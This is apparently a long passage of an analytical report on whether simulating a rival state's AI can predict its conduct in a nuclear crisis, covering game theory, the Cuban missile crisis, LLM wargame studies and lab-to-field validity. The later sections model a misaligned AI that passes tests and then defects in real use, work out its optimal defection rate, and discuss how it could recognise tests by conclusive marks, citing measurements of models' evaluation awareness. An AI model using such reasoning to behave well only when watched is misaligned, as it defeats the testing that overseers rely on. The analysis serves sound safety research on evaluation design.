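French commanders thought the terrain of the Ardennes ruled out an attack there, so their game had only the first two rows and the first two columns. In that smaller game, Germany does better in the north whatever France does, and France's best reply is to reinforce the north, where it expects a payoff of 2. If both sides had known the full table, France could have prepared its counter-attack in the Ardennes, Germany would have attacked in the north, and France would still have got 2. But on Bennett and Dando's account, the Germans knew the French plan and chose the best reply to a reinforced north, which was to attack through the Ardennes. Germany got 5 and France got 0.

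The French choice was rational in the game the French thought they were playing. Someone trying to predict it would have needed to know that game, and an accurate description of the war would have misled them. The fidelity of A's simulation likewise depends on how closely the scenario matches what B's AI will be told, including any mistakes by B's intelligence service, so A would have to predict those mistakes. If A's analysts describe the collision correctly, but B's AI will receive a report that A rammed the ship on purpose, the scenario has low fidelity.

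It is also hard to work backwards from a choice to the game behind it. Trencsenyi wrote a program that takes an observed outcome of the prisoner's dilemma and searches for beliefs and preferences that would make it rational. With preferences limited to four social attitudes, the program found four perceived games that would explain mutual cooperation. Each player could perceive any of these games, so there are 16 combinations.

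Two of the attitudes support cooperation. An altruistic player puts the other side's gains first, while a player with a joint orientation cares about both sides and likes mutual cooperation best. They act alike as long as the other side cooperates. If it defects, the altruist would prefer to keep cooperating, and the player with a joint orientation would prefer to defect in return. Suppose A's stand-in always keeps its missiles off alert, and B's AI holds back in all 300 runs. A can't tell from this record whether B's AI is altruistic or has a joint orientation, and the difference would matter a great deal if one of A's commanders did something rash.

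### Moves that nobody has thought of

Bennett and Dando could write down the full table because they were looking back from the 1970s, but nobody has that table during a crisis. A more recent branch of game theory deals with players who are unaware of some of the moves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes that branch's main idea, the generalized Nash equilibrium.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) defines equilibrium so that a player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe is the true one, and each strategy must be a best response if that game is the true one. Applied to 1940, this definition gives the right answer. The French reinforce the north, and the Germans, who know the larger game and know that the French don't know it, attack through the Ardennes.

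*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) proves that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. The proof combines all the games the players might have in mind into one large game and finds an equilibrium there. This is little use to A, because someone has to list those games first.

Players may also know that they are missing something, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* notes that this can matter quite a bit in practice. A government could allow for it in a model of the crisis by adding a move called "something we have not thought of", with a guess at how likely and how damaging it would be. However, A can't test B's AI on that placeholder, because the AI needs a cable describing what has happened, and A's analysts can't write one about a move they haven't thought of.

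In a 1987 essay on war games, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people can't draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to" them, however rigorous or imaginative they are. Schelling meant this as an argument for playing war games, because an opponent will do things that an analyst working alone would miss. A could let B's AI play thousands of open-ended crises against many different opponents, then add every surprising move to its scenarios. This would probably uncover a good deal, but not facts that were missing from the game. American players in 1962 could have gamed the blockade for a month without a Soviet submarine firing a nuclear torpedo, because they didn't know the submarines carried any.

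### What each side could tell the other

A and B know different parts of the real situation:

| Part of the real situation | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's instructions | What B chooses to disclose | The current text, which B can change |
| The AI's memory | Its contents when B made the copy | Its contents today, but not on the day of the crisis |
| Intelligence reports | Little about B's sources | Its sources, but not what they will report |
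| B's chain of command | The formal structure at best | The formal structure, and roughly how officers behave |
| A's moves | Its plans, which may change | Only guesses |
| Other states and accidents | Only guesses | Only guesses |

B could fill several of A's gaps, but it has good reasons not to. Its intelligence reports would show A what B can see and where its sources are. Its instructions to the AI might show exactly how far A could go before the AI escalated, and Fearon's account of private information explains why a state would hide or misstate that. An honest disclosure could also go out of date quickly. Dixit and colleagues report that during the missile crisis the Presidium twice prepared orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, then cancelled them before they were sent. Even if the Americans had obtained the commander's instructions,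 they would have had to keep checking whether they had changed.

B could not write the scenario by itself either. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. If he had written an honest scenario for testing a Soviet AI in the summer of 1962, it probably would not have included a blockade.

If both sides had pooled everything they knew on 26 October, the Americans would have learned about the torpedo and the Soviet decision to avoid war, and the Soviets would have learned how seriously Washington was considering an attack. This might have ended the crisis that afternoon. But a local commander shot down the U-2 the next day, and neither government could have disclosed his decision on the 26th because he had not yet made it.

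The submarine is an even clearer example. Dixit and colleagues summarise a recent account of what happened when American ships forced it to the surface on 27 October. American planes dropped flares to light their photographs. The submarine's captain thought he was under attack, so he ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The captain of an American destroyer signalled an apology. One Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside to see it because the signal officer ahead of him had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov told the submarine's captain, who cancelled the order. Documents exchanged between Washington and Moscow would not have mentioned that a signal officer might get stuck with his searchlight.

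Pooling information would help the two sides with misunderstandings and secrets, but they still couldn't specify events that depend on chance or on decisions people haven't made yet. Pooling would also change the situation they were trying to describe, because two governments that each knew the other wanted to avoid war would no longer be in the crisis of 26 October.

### A crisis in which the simulation has already happened

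Running the AI changes the situation in a similar way. B knows that A has tested its AI, because B handed over the copy. A uses the test results to decide whether to keep its missiles off alert, and B's AI will probably see what A does. A complete scenario would therefore have to include the simulation and its consequences, which A can't fully describe until it has finished the simulation.

Sometimes any prediction A makes will be wrong, because A acts on the prediction and B's AI responds to what A does. Suppose the AI exploits weakness, escalating if A's missiles are off alert and holding back if they are on alert. Suppose also that A will put its missiles on alert only if it predicts escalation. If A predicts restraint, it leaves them off alert and the AI escalates. If A predicts escalation, it puts them on alert and the AI holds back.

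Probabilities make the problem milder. Let *p* be the chance of restraint that A expects, and suppose that the AI knows *p* and becomes bolder as A becomes more trusting, so that it actually holds back with probability

*r*(*p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*.

If the first scenario tells the AI that A expects no restraint at all, the AI holds back every time. A then expects restraint with certainty, and when a second simulation tells the AI this, it holds back only 20 per cent of the time. A third simulation that includes the 20 per cent figure gives 84 per cent, and a fourth gives about 33 per cent. The results slowly settle at 5/9, or about 56 per cent, which is the only forecast that stays true once the AI knows it. Such a forecast always exists if the AI's response to *p* has no sudden jumps, because a continuous curve that maps the range from 0 to 1 into itself must have a point where the output equals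 the input. But the forecast may not be high enough for A to trust the AI.

The FairBot avoids this problem because its simulations include the program that will respond for A, but A has no copy of its president to include. A can partly remedy this by making its own alert status a feature of the scenario and running the AI with A's missiles on alert and off alert. With the AI that exploits weakness, A would see that standing down leads to escalation. This covers what A does, but not what the AI concludes from it. In a real crisis, the AI might notice that A's missiles are off alert, recall that A had a copy of it, and infer that A is relying on a record of 300 peaceful runs. A could add that information to the scenario and test again, but the new results would then be part of the record. Some AIs may not care what A expects, and the extra rounds would not change their behavior. A can check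 this by varying what the scenario says about earlier tests. The self-reference therefore does not make prediction impossible in general, but it adds a feature to the context that A would not have had to consider if it had never run the simulation.

### Whether crises come in recognisable types

A could reply that it only needs to know how the AI's choice depends on the few features that drive it, such as the time left to decide or a report of a launch, and doesn't need to predict the next crisis. Those features may recur from one crisis to the next. If A had tested how the AI reacts when someone shoots down a plane, for example, it would not have to foresee the loss of a particular U-2.

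Some of the evidence supports this. Brams says that the possible sequences of moves in 1962 changed with every development while the payoffs stayed more or less constant. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that a war game can never be truly predictive because countless small events beyond any decision-maker's control influence wars. But he also argues that valid knowledge of cause and effect is predictive to some extent. On this view, A could learn that short deadlines make B's AI more likely to escalate, even though A could not predict when one would arise.

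History is less encouraging about types of crisis. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Russia, which supported Serbia's objections, gave way the following spring. In 1914 Austria-Hungary confronted Serbia again, Russia mobilised, and a world war followed. The Cuban missile crisis also began with one power trying to present another with an accomplished fact, and it ended in a compromise. An analyst could reasonably put all three in the same class, and the first two even involved the same empires in the same region. But by 1914 Russia had rearmed and had firmer French support, while leaders in Vienna still expected it to back down. It is easy to add those features to the description of the type now, but it was much harder to know in advance which features would matter.

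A has an advantage over historians because it can rerun the AI with any feature of the situation changed. If it could have done the same with the submarine captain, it might have found that he prepares the torpedo when he believes he is under attack and stands down when he sees an apology. These are sensible features to test, and the finding would have been correct. But A could not have used it to predict whether he would see the apology, which depended on a searchlight and a narrow conning tower.

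In the earlier notation, such tests can estimate π, the AI's choice in each class of situation, but not *Q*, the chance that the real crisis will fall into that class. A could ignore *Q* if the AI held back in every class, but B is unlikely to deploy an AI like that, since a state that wants to deter attack needs its forces to respond to one. The AI will probably escalate in at least one class, such as a confirmed missile launch by A, and a false report could put it in that class. If A's possible loss is a thousand times its possible gain, A needs to know that the chance of escalation is below about one in a thousand. In October 1962, Ellsberg's office thought it knew that the risk was similarly low.

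## What crisis simulations show about carry-over to real conduct

A would learn most from watching B's AI decide in a simulated crisis and then in a real one, but nobody has published such a comparison for any AI. Researchers have run crisis simulations, in which language models or people play the leaders of states in a fictional confrontation. The studies with language models show how much conduct can change from one simulated crisis to another. To compare simulated conduct with real conduct, we need studies of people.

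### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which language models led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had the larger army. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns.

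On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. They picked from 30 actions, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000. The models saw only the descriptions. These are some of the levels:

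| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 175 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also added accidents, so any action at level 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

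Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, with victory going to the side that held more territory. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

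GPT-5.2's conduct changed along with its results. Its median peak level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached level 450 or higher in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went above 125. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game. A tester who had seen only one kind could have predicted Claude's peak level in the other fairly well, but would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.2's.

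### A record of restraint that misled its rivals

GPT-5.2's opponents had a small version of A's problem. They could see its signals and actions from the previous five turns and had to predict its next move.

In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear escalation for 18 turns. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but chose only a conventional assault. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort for turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (level 725), which an accident turned into an attack on cities. In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 targeted major cities and won.

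Claude was a good forecaster on average. About 66 per cent of its predictions came within 50 points of what its opponent did, and only 6 per cent were too low by 200 points or more. But on turn 11 it predicted 600 points too low and lost the game as a result. High average accuracy would not help A much either if the misses came in the turns that mattered most.

GPT-5.2 may not have been exploiting its reputation for restraint, as Payne describes. An AI that holds back while it has turns left, and escalates when it is about to lose, could have produced the same history. On turn 19 of the game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 publicly signaled 725, the same level it chose, but Gemini could not see the signal in time. In a third game, GPT-5.2 wrote on the final turn that "there is no future turn to recover". Its opponents knew about the deadlines, but they had only seen how it behaved when it still had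 turns left.

### What else could explain the change

The games with deadlines differed from the open-ended games in other ways too. Players in one deadline scenario read that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and players in another read that they should consider all options because their regime faces destruction. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario. The fairest comparison probably uses the deadline scenario about mining rights, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended scenarios. But the mining contest was also winner-takes-all, so even here the games differed in more than the time available.

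GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing Claude in three of its four open-ended games but in only three of its eight deadline games. This can't fully explain its better results with a deadline, because against Claude it lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games.

With so few games, luck could also have played a part. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance that none came in the four open-ended games. This is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but it is weaker than it looks because Payne searched the same 21 games for many other patterns.

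The accidents are a more serious problem for the headline results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals include accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, spread over 18 of the 21 games. Three actions reached level 1,000, a full nuclear attack. Only Gemini chose that level deliberately. The other two actions were GPT-5.2's, which had chosen 725 and 950 before accidents raised them to 1,000.

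Payne gives GPT-5.2's peaks in the deadline scenarios, and if we replace the two accidental ones with the levels the model chose, its median peak falls from 900 to roughly 790. This is still far above 175, so those two accidents alone don't account for the change in conduct, although other accidents may have raised some of the remaining peaks.

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, a figure that many news stories repeated. That figure includes every game in which a side reached level 450 or higher. Levels 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a game could be included even if no one fired a nuclear weapon.

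The rules favoured escalation, because it gained territory and territory decided the winner. They also gave players little reason to give up territory, although Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. It is harder to explain why no model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American captain's apology helped stop a Soviet submarine from preparing its nuclear torpedo.

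### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

The closest thing to a replication had a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

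League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's models had a fixed list of moves and a set way to win. They say they don't know which of these differences mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. A model that learned from these statements would learn a distorted picture of how leaders decide in private. Payne suggests that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers,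 gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that only a looming defeat could overcome.

A tendency to escalate that came from training would carry over into a real crisis, while one that came from the rules of the game might disappear when those rules no longer applied. But it could reappear if B's government gave the AI an order like Red's, so A would need to run its copy with the objective that B would actually set.

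League and Dawson also noticed a problem with realistic scenarios. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation. If A based its scenario closely on the Cuban missile crisis, B's AI might similarly reproduce the compromise of 1962, and A would learn little about what B's AI would do in a new crisis.

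Some successors to the models in Payne's tournament also behave differently depending on the situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

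*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on many single decisions, whereas Payne used a few long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. Changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences about the danger turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of 380,560 responses.

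In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses.

This result cannot be compared directly with Payne's figure of 95 per cent, because Payne counted games rather than individual decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include at least one case. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's rules, the accidents, the inclusion of threats, or the way each side responds to the other's escalation.

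The benchmark also shows how unreliable a single run would be. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A's 300 runs would reveal most inconsistency of this kind. However, a consistent model may still lack restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

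Changing the country had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

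A country's name can convey real information, so this is not necessarily a framing effect like the ones in matrix games. When China was the acting state, a quarter of the responses the experts reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The results of an informal test of a newer model are harder to explain this way. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of its civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The model struck 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, but never when only the names were swapped. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, so one model's results may not carry over even to a closely related model.

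Conduct in one kind of decision was also a poor guide to conduct in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. So even if B's AI had a record of keeping missiles off alert, A could infer little about whether it would support a treaty to remove them.

A fixed list of answers can hide what a model would otherwise do. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation responses and 39 per cent of the others, usually to combine several options or attach conditions to them. Two experts reviewed the 40 alternatives. For 28 of them, at least one expert could match the alternative to the model's most common earlier answer. The other 12 were real changes, mostly towards restraint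 or cooperation. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

### Earlier wargames and the comparison with experts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five older models in simulations where several AI agents led invented nations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

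*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the human comparison that the later benchmark lacks. The researchers recruited 214 people with experience in areas such as the military, intelligence and government, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the second of two moves, the teams had to respond after a new American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, instructed to simulate teams of similar people.

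The game offered 21 possible actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that were not significantly different from the human teams', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Failing to detect a difference among 48 teams doesn't prove that there is none. The models were poor at representing different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

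A would have to write a stand-in for its own government. If it used a language model to play its president and advisers, the model might produce a plausible average of many officials but fail to capture how the particular people involved would act.

### What the model studies leave unmeasured

Each of these studies either compared one simulated situation with another or compared models with people who were also playing a game. None measured carry-over to a real crisis.

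An AI's conduct can vary widely between simulations and still carry over perfectly to real crises. Suppose an AI escalates in 5 per cent of simulated crises without a deadline and 90 per cent of those with one. If it does the same in real crises, a rival only needs to know whether a crisis will have a deadline to estimate how likely the AI is to escalate. Conversely, an AI could hold back in every simulated crisis and still escalate in a real one.

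The evidence from models is therefore more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. GPT-5.2's deadline games show that it can escalate, and they suggest that A should vary the deadline. A simulation in which an AI holds back doesn't suggest what to vary. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames are useful as stress tests but cannot by themselves show that a model is safe to use.

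### Wargames and real decisions by people

People have played wargames for much longer than language models have, and some of the players later faced similar decisions in office. The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran in the 1960s, are a well-known case. H. R. McMaster describes them in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of how the United States entered the Vietnam War. Two of the games, in April and September 1964, explored whether sustained bombing of North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The United States had not yet begun that bombing. Teams of American officials played the governments involved, and the September players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser.

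In the simulation, bombing did not make North Vietnam back down, and the American side was drawn into a larger war. The real bombing campaign began in March 1965. North Vietnam sent more troops south, and by 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam.

A should be careful about what it concludes from this striking success. The North Vietnamese side was played by Americans, who seem to have judged North Vietnam's resolve well. That shows that informed people can sometimes predict a rival, not that a decision-maker does in reality what it did in a game. The players on the American side are a closer parallel to B's AI, because some of them helped make the real decisions, and their government did escalate as their team had. But SIGMA is a single case, and people remember it partly because it turned out to be right. A fair test would also count all the wargames whose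 predictions were wrong.

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) avoids some of this selection by examining a larger set of games, 26 political-military wargames that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. Pauly found from declassified records that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the real conduct of American leaders, who did not use them in those years, including in Vietnam.

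The agreement is encouraging but can't establish how rare nuclear use would be in a severe crisis. Even if none of 26 independent games had included nuclear use, the true rate in such games could still have been as high as 11 per cent, by the formula A used for its 300 runs. Real crises provide even less evidence, because leaders have come close to using nuclear weapons in so few of them. We also can't conclude that people are more restrained than the models in Payne's tournament, because the scenarios, rules and ways of winning were different.

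Some human games did end in nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes one of them, a 1983 American wargame called Proud Prophet. The game shocked its participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that escalation could be controlled. If a game changes its players' plans, their later restraint does not mean that the game was wrong about what they would have done before. The same could happen with AI if B retrained its system after seeing it escalate in a joint test.

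### Laboratory games and everyday conduct

Choices in a wargame can rarely be compared directly with real conduct, because the crisis portrayed may never happen. Economists can make such a comparison by having people play a game for money and then observing the same people in an ordinary situation. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez did this in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019). Their participants played standard games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. The researchers also gave them chances to help outside the games, such as donating to charity or helping someone carry boxes, and asked how they had behaved in the past.

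Choices in the games poorly predicted both. The two researchers also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between conduct in the laboratory and the field. With a correlation this weak, knowing how someone played only slightly improves a guess about how they will act in the field. For example, if half of the participants are generous in a game and half help in the field, 57 per cent of the generous players would help, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

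A correlation shows whether the people who cooperate most in a game also cooperate most elsewhere, but A needs to know one AI's actual rate of escalation. The correlation can stay high even if everyone in a study becomes much less cooperative outside the laboratory, as long as their ranking stays the same. It can also be close to zero when conduct carries over well, if almost everyone cooperates in both settings.

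The weak correlation also has two causes that A could partly avoid, one of which is noise. A person usually plays each game only once or a few times, so chance strongly affects the result, as it does with a single request to carry boxes. In a common statistical model, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the reliabilities were 0.5 for the game and 0.3 for the field behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of about 0.36. A can remove nearly all the noise on the simulated side by running B's AI thousands of times.

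The other cause is that sharing money in a laboratory is very different from carrying boxes. A study like this tests whether a general tendency to cooperate shows up in unrelated situations, whereas A's analysts would try to reproduce the situation they care about. They could also start the AI with the same memory and instructions each time, which is impossible with a person, who comes to each decision in a different mood and with new memories. If B's AI received the same inputs in a real crisis as in the simulation, and ran in the same way, it would choose with the same probabilities. A president might choose differently in a real crisis than in a wargame, because a wargame can't reproduce the fear that real danger brings.

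The human results are a good reason not to treat cooperation as a fixed trait that a convenient game can measure, but A cannot take a number from them and apply it to B's AI. B also has much more to gain from misleading A than the participants had from misleading the economists.

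## When the AI can tell a simulation from the real situation

A's analysts could describe a crisis accurately and still be misled if B's AI takes the scenario for a test. Most of the mismatches described so far are errors about the world. If A's scenarios allow six hours for a decision and the real crisis allows ten minutes, A can add scenarios with short deadlines. But every scenario A writes is a simulation, so if the AI behaves differently in simulations, A can't discover this by changing the deadline, language or layout.

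If the AI can always tell a simulation from the real situation, the bound on its real rate of defection allows any rate from 0 to 100%. A can ignore the difference only if the AI can't detect it or would make the same choice anyway. So A needs to know how well the AI recognises simulations, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and how recognising them changes its behaviour.

### An AI that behaves well in order to pass

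In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out what tests can show about an AI that takes the testing into account. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If it never defects (writes code with a security flaw) in those tests, the company then uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect once it is in use.

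A misaligned AI that takes the tests into account would defect less often than in a simple analysis with a fixed defection rate, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of alignment. If misaligned AIs defected on 1 per cent of all inputs, one would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, and a clean record would almost prove that an AI was aligned.

Suppose that it can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. It then has to defect with the same probability *p* on every input. Suppose also that it gets 1 point for each defection in real use and nothing otherwise. Its expected score is

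(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

Suppose an AI must get through 1,000 test inputs without defecting before it is used on 10,000 real ones, and that it defects at random at the same rate in both. A higher rate lowers its chance of passing but raises the number of defections it can expect if it passes. If it defects once in 100 inputs, it will almost certainly fail. If it defects once in 10,000, it will pass about 90 per cent of the time but can then expect only one defection. The rate that maximises its expected number of defections is 1 in 1,001, at which it passes about 37 per cent of the time and then defects about 10 times.

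With *n* tests, the AI's best defection rate is 1/(*n* + 1), so it defects less often as the number of tests grows. This keeps its chance of passing them all near 37 per cent however many there are. A clean record therefore lowers the company's estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned from 50 to 27 per cent, and a longer clean record would barely change that estimate.

In the strait, A leaves its missiles off alert if the AI passes the tests. The escalation rate that is best for the AI doesn't depend on how often it will be used, so the calculation also applies to a single crisis. Slightly more than 1,000 tests would keep even a hostile AI below A's threshold of one escalation in 1,001 crises, if it had these payoffs and could not recognise the tests.

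The AI's best policy depends heavily on its payoffs. If it faces 1,000 tests and complying in real use is worth even a thousandth as much to it as defecting, its best policy is never to defect. If complying in real use is as bad for the AI as defecting is good, its best policy is to defect about half the time, and the tests will almost certainly catch it.

### When some situations give themselves away

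If the AI can always recognise a test, it can comply in all 1,000 tests and defect in all 10,000 real uses, so a clean record doesn't move the company's estimate from 50 per cent. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. The cars show that a system can do this without intentions of its own.

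An AI that usually can't tell a test from real use may sometimes see a conclusive mark, one that appears only in tests or only in real use. A misaligned AI complies when it sees the mark of a test and defects when it sees the mark of real use. When it sees no mark, its choice depends on whether marks are common in tests or in real use.

Suppose tests never carry a mark, but a share *q* of real uses do. The absence of a mark is then evidence of a test, and the AI can wait for a marked use before defecting. With the payoffs above, it never defects without a mark if *q* is at least 1/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 tests, marking one real use in 1,000 is enough. If one real use in 100 is marked, the AI passes every test and then defects about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Adding a million more tests would not change this.

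Now suppose instead that 99 per cent of the tests carry a mark and real uses never do. The AI complies in the marked tests, so only about ten of the 1,000 tests put it at any risk. Its best rate of defection without a mark is about 10 per cent, roughly what it would be if the company had run only those ten tests. The results for a misaligned AI, after 1,000 tests, are:

| What the AI can recognise | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 real uses if it passes |
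|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | about 10 |
| 99% of tests | 37% | about 1,000 |
| 1% of real uses | 100% | about 100 |
| Every test | 100% | 10,000 |

The company would see the same clean record in all four cases, so it can't tell from the record which one it is in.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume in their model that testers recognise every defection, but they point out that a misaligned AI might choose the most harmful action that testers would not count as defection, such as moving missile crews in what looks like a precaution. They present the model as an illustration and warn against concluding from it that a large enough set of tests would make any AI safe.

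### The evidence that only a real crisis contains

A real crisis would probably carry many conclusive marks. B's command system would give the AI months of radar tracks, routine messages from hundreds of units, and orders authenticated with codes that B would never share with A. A's analysts could not produce valid codes, and although they could invent the radar tracks and messages, they would find it hard to make them all consistent. Almost every real crisis would therefore contain something that none of A's simulations did, and *q* would be close to 1.

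B might use the same codes in its own drills, so a valid code would not prove that a crisis was real. But it would show that A had not staged the crisis, and an AI that held back only to reassure A would need to know nothing more to stop holding back. Recursive joint simulation avoids this problem only because its programs receive nothing except the results of earlier simulations.

The marks that distinguish a simulation from the real situation are harmless if the AI's choice doesn't depend on them. An AI that holds back because it expects war to be bad for B has no reason to behave differently in A's tests. The model therefore leaves open whether B's AI will betray A. In the model, A can't rule out betrayal by running more simulations, so its confidence has to come partly from what it knows about the AI's aims.

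An AI could also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for a simulation. If it had been through thousands of simulated crises and no real ones, it would have some reason to doubt the first real one, despite all the signs that it was real. Whether its behavior in simulations carries over depends on what it treats as real, even if it is wrong. An AI that took every crisis for a test might behave the same way in A's simulations and in the strait, in which case A's record of the simulations would be a good guide to its real conduct.

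### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work badly for another.

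The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real transcript, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

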